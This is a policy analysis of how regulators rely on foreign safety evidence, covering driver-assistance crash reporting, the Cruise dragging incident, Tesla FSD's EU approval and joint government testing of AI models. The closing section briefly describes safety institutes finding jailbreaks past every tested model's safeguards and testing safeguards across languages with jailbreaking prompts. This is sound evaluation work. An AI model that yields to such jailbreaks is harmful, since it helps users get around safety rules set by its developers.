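The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order a recall. It examined NHTSA's database while investigating two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) counts the driver assistance reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the total, Ford filed 35, and nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each.

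Tesla reported about seventy times as many crashes as Ford, but that ratio overstates any difference in danger because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically. 83% of Tesla's reports began that way, and without them it would have had about 400. Ford's data programmes didn't transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and 16 of its 35 reports came from drivers or their representatives. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from NTSB investigators after about a month. Since the deadline runs from the day the company finds out, a company that collects little data can comply fully and still report very few crashes.

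The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to close this gap by extending the duty to any company technically able to detect crashes. The agency answered in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that its definition already covers information from any source, and left the definition unchanged. This answer is weak because the information still has to reach the company. The NTSB has a better proposal, which is for NHTSA to require that new cars with such systems automatically notify their manufacturer of a reportable crash.

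NHTSA also doesn't collect fleet sizes or mileage under the order, and in May 2026 it declined to start. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism, and its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers not to assume the data are statistically representative. Suppose one carmaker reports 200 crashes and another 20. If drivers used the first company's system for 4 billion km and the second's for 100 million, the second has four times the crash rate. A foreign regulator can't calculate these rates from the public file, so it should ask each company how far its customers have driven with the system on.

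Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. A foreign regulator needs these fields to judge whether the system and conditions match its own, and what went wrong. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla had redacted. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem. Autopilot is Tesla's older driver assistance system, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is its more capable one. If Tesla redacts the version, outsiders may not know which was on.

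### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it.

Cruise briefed the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the company did not mention the dragging. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that staff had planned to rely on the video to show what happened and had not pointed out the dragging. Internet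 problems had probably prevented officials in some meetings from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then halted driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million NHTSA penalty for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

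Cruise had been preparing services in Dubai and Tokyo. A regulator in either city who relied on the company's early account would have learned that a human driver caused the first impact and that the robotaxi braked and stopped. Both statements were true and made the car look good, but the rest of the recording showed a serious fault.

A receiving authority should therefore ask for the original video and vehicle log of any serious crash, both running until the car comes to rest. It should also ask for every version of the report that the company filed at home, because the differences show what the company added later. The authority may still need the company's help to read the raw data. In the Ford cases, NTSB investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier.

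### Why one failure can outweigh a clean record

A mistake by one human driver reveals little about other drivers, but Cruise's cars shared their software. After one car dragged a pedestrian in a crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars because any of them might have done so in the same circumstances. A clean record is much harder to interpret, because it may reflect good software, easy conditions or poor reporting.

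Suppose a fault causes a crash once every 10 million km on average, and a fleet has driven 30 million km abroad. If the operator reports every crash, a system with this fault has only a 5% chance of a clean record, so a clean record is good evidence that the fault is absent. If only one crash in five reaches the authorities, the chance rises to 55% and a clean record is only weak evidence. If the fault affects only the car's handling of trams and the foreign cities have none, the chance is 100%. But a single confirmed crash caused by the fault proves that it exists, even if reporting is poor.

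This asymmetry concerns whether a fault exists, not how often it causes harm. Every system that drives far enough will have confirmed failures, so a regulator that refused all such systems would admit none, even those much safer than human drivers. After a failure abroad, the regulator should ask whether the fault is still there and how much harm it could do locally.

The company may answer that its local software is different, as RDW said of Tesla's European and American versions. That can be a good answer, but a company that dismisses its American crashes for this reason can't count its American miles towards European approval. The company has the code and the crash data, so it can rerun the failed situation on the local version and show the result. The receiving authority usually can't, which is a good reason to make the company prove that the fault is gone.

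### Acting before an investigation closes

Companies can also point out that an investigation is only an allegation until it ends. This applies to two NHTSA investigations of FSD. NHTSA opened one in 2024 after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. In spring 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million cars and could lead to a recall. The other, opened in 2025, concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, leading to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. Both were still open in June 2026, when the European Transport Safety Council cited them in *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)* (2026), a letter urging ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval of FSD yet.

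A crash in Texas that month shows the danger of acting on early reports. On 19 June a Tesla going more than 70 mph on a residential street in Katy hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that FSD was on. On 30 June, ETSC (2026) cited the crash in asking who would investigate a similar one in Europe. In July, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Local police had found the same, according to *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026). ETSC's question was still fair, but a regulator that had rejected FSD because of this crash would have been wrong. The crash could still count as an FSD crash in NHTSA's data, since the order includes any use in the previous 30 seconds.

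Regulators can't wait for every investigation to finish before responding, however. The NTSB took two years to report on the Ford crashes, and a developer may replace its software many times in that period. A receiving authority can match its response to what investigators have established so far. An open investigation into poor visibility is enough reason to obscure a car's cameras on a test track and see whether the car warns the driver. A preliminary finding against the system could justify a permit condition, such as disabling the system in fog. Authorities should normally refuse or suspend a permit only for a confirmed fault that the company can't show it has fixed. They should act sooner if deaths follow one another quickly, as China did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

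### What Europe can learn from the BlueCruise crashes

On 31 March 2026, the NTSB finished its investigation of two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. In each, a Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the system braked. The crashes killed three people. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, though alcohol also contributed to the one in Philadelphia.

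Investigators found weaknesses in the camera system that checks whether the driver is watching the road. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for one second in total. Each glance reset the warning timer, although none lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same model and confirmed that the camera recorded looking at a phone there as looking at the road.

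BlueCruise also has approval for hands-free motorway driving in several European countries, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*. A European authority could repeat the phone test in an afternoon with a locally bought Ford. The weakness lies in how the camera system interprets a glance and has little to do with American roads, so the authority would not have to show that the Texas crash could happen in Spain. The test would also show whether the European version is better, which it may be, since the EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

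The NTSB recommended that Ford improve the monitoring in new vehicles and stop drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. Ford doesn't have to comply. NHTSA, which can demand a recall, was also investigating BlueCruise in March, according to Carrier Management (2026).

Regulators should read foreign investigators' findings in the original reports. ETSC told ministers in a letter that the NTSB had concluded that these systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". In its report, the NTSB attributes this conclusion to an IIHS study of older Nissans and BMWs. ETSC also reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, used the phrase about the whole industry. The conclusion may well be true of Ford's BlueCruise too, but the study did not test that system.

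### Who would investigate in Europe?

ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB. EU law requires member states to have independent investigators for aircraft, railway and shipping accidents, but not for road crashes. Some countries, including the Netherlands and Finland, have national boards that can investigate road crashes, but no agency does this for Europe as a whole, even though a car with the same software may be sold in many countries.

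On 1 July 2026 a Swiss representative asked RDW whether it would analyse in-service data for countries that adopt its approval of FSD. RDW replied that if a problem arose in such a country, it would contact the authorities there and discuss it. That answer doesn't settle who would extract the car's data, publish the findings or alert the other countries. According to the NTSB, EU rules effectively require crash recorders to capture whether driver assistance was on, while American rules don't. A European crash may therefore leave better evidence than an American one, but it isn't clear who would be responsible for examining it.

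ETSC wants authorities to treat these crashes more like aviation incidents, because a software fault affects every car that runs the same system. ETSC is right, though Europe could do this without a new agency. In aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed and built can take part. For a car, the country where the crash happened could lead with help from the authority that granted the approval, and it would have to send its findings to every country that recognised the approval.

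### Getting confidential records

NHTSA holds the unredacted crash reports but says it can't release confidential business information to third parties, even American state governments. A foreign transport ministry is unlikely to get that information either.

Regulators in other fields have legal ways to share such material. American rules allow the FDA to give foreign regulators confidential company information if they commit in writing to protect it, and the FDA and EU authorities already exchange inspection reports on drug factories. Members of the IMDRF can warn one another in confidence about serious problems with medical devices. The AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality arrangements. SB 53 is narrower, since it lets California officials send incident reports to the federal government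 and state agencies but doesn't mention foreign authorities.

New agreements of this kind for vehicles would take time to negotiate. Meanwhile, a receiving authority can ask the company for its own reports, which it is free to share. The authority could make every permit conditional on receiving regular figures for distance driven and, within the same five days, an unredacted copy of each crash report the company files abroad about the same system. It should also require the company to let the two regulators discuss those reports, since California's DMV learned of the dragging only because another agency mentioned it.

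## Tesla's driver assistance in Europe: one approval, many regulators

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for use in the Netherlands. The other 26 EU governments then had to decide whether to rely on RDW's work. Some relied on it within weeks, some asked for changes, and France refused but later reversed its decision.

FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, in towns and on motorways, while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. In October, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

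### How Article 39 works

RDW could not approve FSD under the ordinary rules because FSD breaks some of them. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, limits what such a system may do on its own. Tesla's *Article 39 - FSD (Supervised) Dashboard*, a long file of evidence that the company prepared for regulators, lists five exemptions it asked for:

1. On motorways, the car may start manoeuvres such as lane changes itself, and need not ask the driver to hold the wheel as long as it can monitor the driver visually.
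2. It may do the same on all other roads.
3. It may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver for not paying attention.
4. It may corner harder than the Regulation allows.
5. It may exceed the speed limit it has detected, to keep up with the traffic around it.

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 allows exemptions for new technology. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), the manufacturer must show one national authority that the technology is at least as safe as the current rules require. That authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. Each of the other member states can decide whether to recognise it.

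For the approval to be valid throughout the EU, the European Commission must authorise it, and the member states vote on this in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the proposal fails, the Dutch approval and all the national decisions that recognised it become invalid, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

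If the states vote in favour, the Commission also has to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer can use the same exemptions.

Article 39 combines two of the degrees of reliance. Before the vote, a receiving authority can read the file, ask questions and wait. If the vote succeeds, it must recognise the decision, even if it voted against. Sceptical authorities therefore have the most influence before the vote, and several used it. Ford's European approval for BlueCruise also came through Article 39.

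### What RDW tested

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that lasted more than 18 months. RDW spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather, and made more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

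This is far more work than most countries could repeat, and much of it concerned European roads. But 1.8 million km is too little to measure a crash rate. According to Tesla's dashboard, European customers driving modern Teslas by hand in the first ten months of 2025 had about 0.18 crashes per million km that set off an airbag or a similar restraint. That rate implies only about 0.3 such crashes in 1.8 million km, so having no such crashes would prove almost nothing. Trained test drivers also sat behind the wheel, ready to prevent a crash.

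The European tests are more informative about events that happen often. Tesla's engineers drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome 611 times and had over 230,000 encounters with things like junctions, crossings and bus stops. An encounter counted as a failure if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or legal. By Tesla's count, drivers took over at about one traffic light in 40 and one stop sign in 14. Tesla classed none of these failures as safety-critical. The system gave way to trams in all 1,181 encounters. If these encounters had been independent, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails to give way less than once in about 400 encounters, but many were repeats of the same junction on the same route.

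In Europe, automatic emergency braking, another frequent event, occurred much less often with FSD on than when customers drove by hand, except on local streets. There the rates were about the same, at 683 interventions per million miles with FSD and 654 without it. The FSD rate is based on only 37 events, and children play and cyclists share the lane on these streets, so a receiving authority should ask for more driving there.

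In April, RDW called FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. In June, it made the weaker claim that FSD was "at least as safe". That is easier to defend, but neither claim quite answers ETSC's question. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter sent six days after the approval, the safety group asked for evidence of benefits beyond those of the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. A system can be as safe as BlueCruise and still add no safety benefit to a car that has those features.

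### What 24 million kilometres can prove

RDW reported that by mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the 3 / r rule, having no relevant incidents over that distance shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.125 per million km, or one incident every 8 million km.

How good that is depends on what RDW counts as relevant, which its explanation doesn't define.

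| If "relevant" means | Expected in 24 million km of driving by hand | What a clean record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision Tesla's cars record | About 17 | Strong evidence that driving with FSD is safer |
| A crash that sets off an airbag | About 4 | Fairly good evidence that it is safer |
| A death | Far below 1 | Almost nothing |

The first two expected figures come from the European benchmark in Tesla's dashboard. For deaths, 24 million km is about 5% of the 442 million km that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

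RDW might also define "relevant" more narrowly, excluding crashes in which another driver was at fault or the Tesla driver had taken over just before the impact. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that in November RDW said it had not had to intervene over any relevant incident since April. This describes RDW's response only to incidents that someone had judged relevant. A receiving authority should ask for the definition and for a list of the incidents RDW judged irrelevant.

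The record also reflects how the car and driver perform together, so dangerous errors that an alert driver corrects don't appear in it. That is a fair way to judge a driver assistance system, but only while drivers remain as alert as they were in the first two months.

### The dispute over Tesla's American figures

Tesla has made much bolder claims about FSD than RDW has. In *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, Kirkham and Mannes of Reuters reported on letters and emails they obtained under public records laws. In November 2024 Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report. Soon after the Dutch approval, it sent Swedish officials a slide presentation claiming that Teslas using FSD go more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives.

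Traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that these figures are misleading, for three main reasons:

- **Different crashes.** Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but took the American average from a category that includes far less severe ones. According to a letter from two US senators, Office of Senator Markey (2026), that category was crashes after which a vehicle was towed, although federal data on airbag crashes were available.
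- **Different cars.** The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features.
- **Impossible replacement.** The figure of 32,000 lives assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles.

The first error alone can create a large apparent safety advantage where none exists. If one towed crash in three set off an airbag, a Tesla driver who crashed as often as everyone else would appear three times as safe.

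The senators also raised two objections about missing crashes. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. And a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications may never reach Tesla's database. The first objection is weakened by the fact that a 30-second window would also count some crashes that a driver caused well after switching the system off. It would be best to publish the figures for both windows.

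European officials gave the American claims different weight. The Swedish Transport Agency told Reuters that it looks "beyond headline figures". A Norwegian official told Tesla owners who had written in to demand approval that Tesla's figures were self-produced and hard to match with official accident statistics. A Greek regulator, however, justified the country's plan to approve FSD by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not say whether those data were Tesla's.

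RDW replied that it doesn't rely on marketing claims or external statistics. Two days after the Reuters report, it also denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). In its own explanation, RDW says it compared recent Teslas without FSD to test cars that had driven in Europe using FSD.

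Tesla's account is different. Most of the crash data in its dashboard are American, and Tesla says it spent several months validating them with RDW. In September it called the dashboard "one of the key pieces of evidence used to support the Netherlands approval". Both accounts could be true if RDW checked the American data but based its decision on the European data. Receiving authorities need to know which data the decision relied on, because RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. They should ask RDW whether it would have reached the same conclusion without the American data.

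### A better comparison with a smaller advantage

The dashboard corrects the worst faults of the marketing figures. It uses the same definition of a crash for both groups, compares modern Teslas with modern Teslas, and separates road types. The table gives its rates of airbag crashes per million km for January to October 2025, converted from miles.

| Road | US, by hand | US, with FSD | Europe, by hand | US FSD compared with Europe by hand |
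|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | No difference |
| Main roads | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −43% |
| Busy urban streets | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −16% |
| Local streets | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 | −4% |

Within the United States, FSD's rate is 40% to 69% lower than the rate for driving by hand, depending on the road. That is a large advantage, but far less than sevenfold. Compared with Europeans driving the same kind of car by hand, FSD has no advantage on motorways, and any advantage on local streets could be due to chance.

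FSD may still help on European motorways. Europeans may crash less because their roads are better, in which case FSD should also crash less there. American data can't show whether FSD's crash rate or its percentage reduction in crashes would carry over to Europe. The first would mean no benefit on motorways, while the second would mean 45% fewer airbag crashes there.

Tesla also acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch FSD on when the road is easy and drive themselves when it isn't. The company rightly calls its results associations rather than proof of causation.

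### The first crash figures from European customers

On 1 September Tesla published safety data from the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania. According to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*, cars using FSD had 12 collisions between April and August, three of them on motorways, while Teslas driven manually had 627. Tesla said that FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions, based on more than 100 million km of driving.

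The raw counts can't be compared without the distance each group drove, which Reuters doesn't give but which can be estimated. For 12 and 627 collisions to produce a ratio of 4.1, people must have driven about 13 times as far by hand as with FSD. If the 100 million km covered both groups, FSD's share would be only about 7 million km, but RDW had already counted 24 million km in the Netherlands by June. The 100 million km is therefore probably the distance driven with FSD alone, which would mean about 0.12 collisions per million km.

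At that rate, RDW's 24 million km would have included about three collisions. So "no relevant incidents" probably did not mean "no collisions".

Twelve collisions are few, but enough to rule out luck, because the ratio lies between about 2.3 and 8 after allowing for random variation. Road types don't explain it either. If Europeans used FSD on the same mix of roads as Americans do, with more motorway driving, that alone would lower the collision rate by about 17% and leave an advantage of about 3.4 times.

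The harder problem is that drivers choose when to use the system. Someone who takes over in a confusing roundabout and crashes ten seconds later would count as driving by hand, if Tesla applied its usual five-second rule. For a fairer test, Tesla could compare all collisions of cars whose owners have FSD, whether it was on or off, with those of similar cars without it. That would remove the effect of drivers choosing easy moments to use FSD, though people who pay for it may still differ from those who don't.

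Even with these faults, the five-country figures are better evidence for a European regulator than figures from billions of kilometres driven in America. They come from ordinary customers using the European software in European traffic. But they include no winter driving, and little driving on mountain roads because all five countries are fairly flat.

### How the receiving authorities responded

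Denmark, Estonia, Belgium and Lithuania were among the first to recognise the Dutch approval. Denmark could at least look at local results, since Tesla had driven its Copenhagen route 32 times. Neither Denmark nor Estonia is among the eight countries where Tesla reports the most test driving. Relying on RDW was reasonable for a small authority, which could hardly have matched 3,000 hours of testing. But an authority that did so still chose to accept the risk before larger countries had finished asking questions.

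Finland did not recognise the approval until November. In June, Traficom was positive overall and accepted that FSD often makes safer decisions than a person, but it worried about what happens when FSD makes a mistake. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grasp it, possibly while FSD is turning it, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. On a slippery road at speed, grasping the wheel might take too long.

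Traficom also asked about overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills. Tesla warns in its manual that the system doesn't work at its best on sharply curving roads, yet the software may still overtake there. These are good questions for a receiving authority because each links a local condition to a possible harm and suggests a test. Tesla reports about 64,000 km of FSD test driving in Finland, and its test drivers have had Finnish permits for several years, so some of the evidence may already exist.

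The third Finnish concern was speed. Drivers could set FSD to travel up to 50% above the limit, though not above 120 km/h on Finnish motorways. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, they could set it to 120 km/h. Tesla argued that the margin was necessary when the car misreads a limit or when everyone else is driving faster. Traficom answered that speeding is very common in Finland and that drivers might use the setting to speed.

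Sweden objected to the speed margin too, as did France and Croatia, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Croatia has since approved the system. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) objected on legal grounds and urged member states to reject two of the speed functions.

Germany's transport ministry negotiated, and announced on 6 October that it would support EU-wide approval with a 10% margin over the speed limit, according to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The ministry conceded that slightly exceeding the limit can help traffic flow. It had also objected to the name "Full Self-Driving", and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported the change to "Tesla Assisted Driving" three days later. Tesla still sells the system as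 "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the changes on 3 November at Tesla's request. Drivers can now set a speed margin of at most 10%, which resets to zero each time the car starts, and other speed functions are off by default. RDW judged that the changes would not harm the car's driving and that the existing approval could stand, and it informed the nine other countries that had recognised the approval. This was a sensible way to handle a lower speed cap.

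Finland recognised the approval a week later. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that Traficom wanted customers to learn the system before the hardest part of winter and warned that snow, slush and dirt can interfere with it. The changes to the speed settings dealt with one of Finland's concerns. A lower speed leaves drivers more time to take the wheel, but that doesn't prove an ordinary driver can do so in time on an icy bend.

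France changed its position the most. Its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, rejected the system in July, according to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026). In September France said it would run its own tests, and on 4 December Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour. By then Tesla had cut the speed margin and tightened driver monitoring. The French ministry also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond quickly to French drivers' feedback.

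A receiving authority with doubts should run local tests before changing its position, as France did. But the Reuters report of the announcement gives no test results, so other countries can't learn from them. Outsiders also can't tell whether France changed its mind because the car passed or because Tesla made concessions. Publishing the results would help Tesla if the tests went well, and the other 26 governments should know about any weaknesses before they vote.

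### Evidence and acceptable risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Tests with a few dozen ordinary drivers on a test track and a frozen lake could show whether a driver can regain control on ice. Monitoring could show whether people pay less attention after six months with the system, a question ETSC raised in April. Tesla's dashboard shows that drivers using FSD in European test cars checked their mirrors or surroundings slightly more often before changing lanes than those driving by hand. But those drivers worked for Tesla, and a bored commuter may behave differently. Tesla says it has given regulators similar results from people who are not trained safety drivers, though only from demonstration drives.

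The disagreement over the speed margin was mostly about how much speeding a car should help its driver do, which governments had to decide. Nobody doubted that the car could travel 50% above the limit, or that a faster impact is worse. A car doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. With a 10% margin, it could do 33 km/h, which gives it 1.21 times the energy it would have at the limit.

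Tesla offered an analysis of 680 moments in Europe when FSD was exceeding the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of them, the car was going no faster than the median of the traffic around it. This shows that the car keeps up with other traffic, but not that keeping up with speeding traffic is acceptable, which was the point in dispute.

The two sorts of disagreement need different remedies. Germany resolved its objection to speeding by negotiating a lower number, without any new crash data, and that was appropriate. Finland's doubts about icy roads shouldn't be settled the same way, because a compromise between governments doesn't make it easier for a driver to take over the steering. RDW granted the approval, and its engineers may know more about FSD than anyone else in Europe outside Tesla, but that gives them no special authority to decide what risks other countries should accept, such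 as how much speeding Swedes should tolerate.

RDW compared FSD with other driver assistance systems, Tesla compared it with modern Teslas driven by hand, and ETSC compared it with cars that have only the compulsory safety features. Evidence can show how FSD performs against each benchmark, but governments must decide which one it has to beat. Article 39 only partly settles this, by requiring safety equivalent to the current rules.

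### A confidential file

Most of the evidence stayed out of public view for months. In November 2025, while the application was still open, RDW refused to share details because they were commercially sensitive. In June, it gave the same reason for not always being able to answer questions about the approval. Tesla says it shared the dashboard with the other member states' regulators in April, but the public did not see it until September.

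RDW has legitimate reasons for confidentiality. Manufacturers would tell it less if their source code or sensor designs might reach competitors, and it has to follow the law on type approval. A receiving authority can also work with a confidential file if it gets the whole file.

But the dashboard contains crash counts, distances and pass rates, which reveal little about how the software works. Tesla published them itself when it wanted votes, which weakens the argument that secrecy was necessary. Publication also lets readers check Tesla's claims. Tesla claims in the dashboard's summary that FSD in America outperforms manual driving in Europe on every class of road, but the table beneath it shows that the two are level on motorways when the manually driven cars are modern Teslas. A spokesperson for ETSC told Reuters that Tesla should give its data to a university for a qualified researcher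 to verify. That would be a good condition for an approval covering 27 countries.

RDW could also publish more of its own work without exposing Tesla's, including the situations it tested, how often the system failed in each, and its definition of a relevant incident. Without that information, foreign regulators that rely on RDW, and citizens who want to judge their decision to do so, have little evidence beyond RDW's reputation.

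### The position before the vote

The committee has discussed FSD at two meetings without voting. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, cites a Reuters report that a draft agenda lists a vote for the first time, after the date moved from 1 to 7 and then to 15 December. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) described a vote on 15 December as only possible. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders on 3 December that he expected approval that month.

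Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed that FSD needs further safety-related changes before it can be approved across the EU. If so, the version the states approve will differ from the one that produced the April to August figures, and RDW should tell the states what has changed.

The count is close to the fifteen countries required. Ten, including the Netherlands, had approved the system by early November, and Finland became the eleventh. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted twelve with Italy. Germany and France would make fourteen. This assumes that every country that has recognised the approval will also vote for it, but none has to. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population, and most of the others are small, so a vote from Spain or Poland would help Tesla much more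 than one from Malta.

A successful vote would open every EU country to FSD in early January, before European customers have driven it through a whole winter. RDW already requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. The member states should approve FSD only if they receive those reports too, with distances and collisions broken down by country, road type and weather. Finland could then find out by spring whether its concern about slippery roads was justified.

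## AI model tests repeated by several governments

RDW's tests of Tesla's system led to an approval that other governments could recognise or reject. Government tests of large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually lead only to a report, so a regulator abroad has no decision to recognise. It can still accept the results as data or treat them as a warning.

Between 2024 and 2025, a group of governments ran three joint exercises to find out how well AI models can be tested in several countries. This should be easier than testing cars, because a developer can give testers in London and Nairobi exactly the same software, but even a test of school arithmetic at first gave different scores in different countries.

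### What AI safety institutes do

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to test them better. For example, they measure how much a model could help someone break into a computer network. They also look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

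Ten governments coordinate this work through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

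Most of these institutes have no power to license a model or keep it off the market. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, is a research organisation inside a government department. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Even so, it doesn't approve models before release.

### November 2024: three institutes, one model

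In the network's pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that they chose familiar public tests, including two that were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to compare their methods.

For the arithmetic test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, more than six points below the American one. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so more than 60% of the mistakes it had first counted came from the testing set-up.

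| Institute | Arithmetic, after corrections | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The gap in scores on this test came from differences in the instructions, not a bug. The American testers asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the British and Singaporean testers gave it basic ones. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the American run.

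Basic instructions may better show what an ordinary user would get, and careful ones what the model can do at its best. The choice matters a great deal when the test is for a dangerous ability. A low score at designing a computer virus may mean that the model can't do it, or only that the testers didn't try very hard. A regulator who relies on a reassuring foreign result needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

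### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part. The testers put about 700 prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

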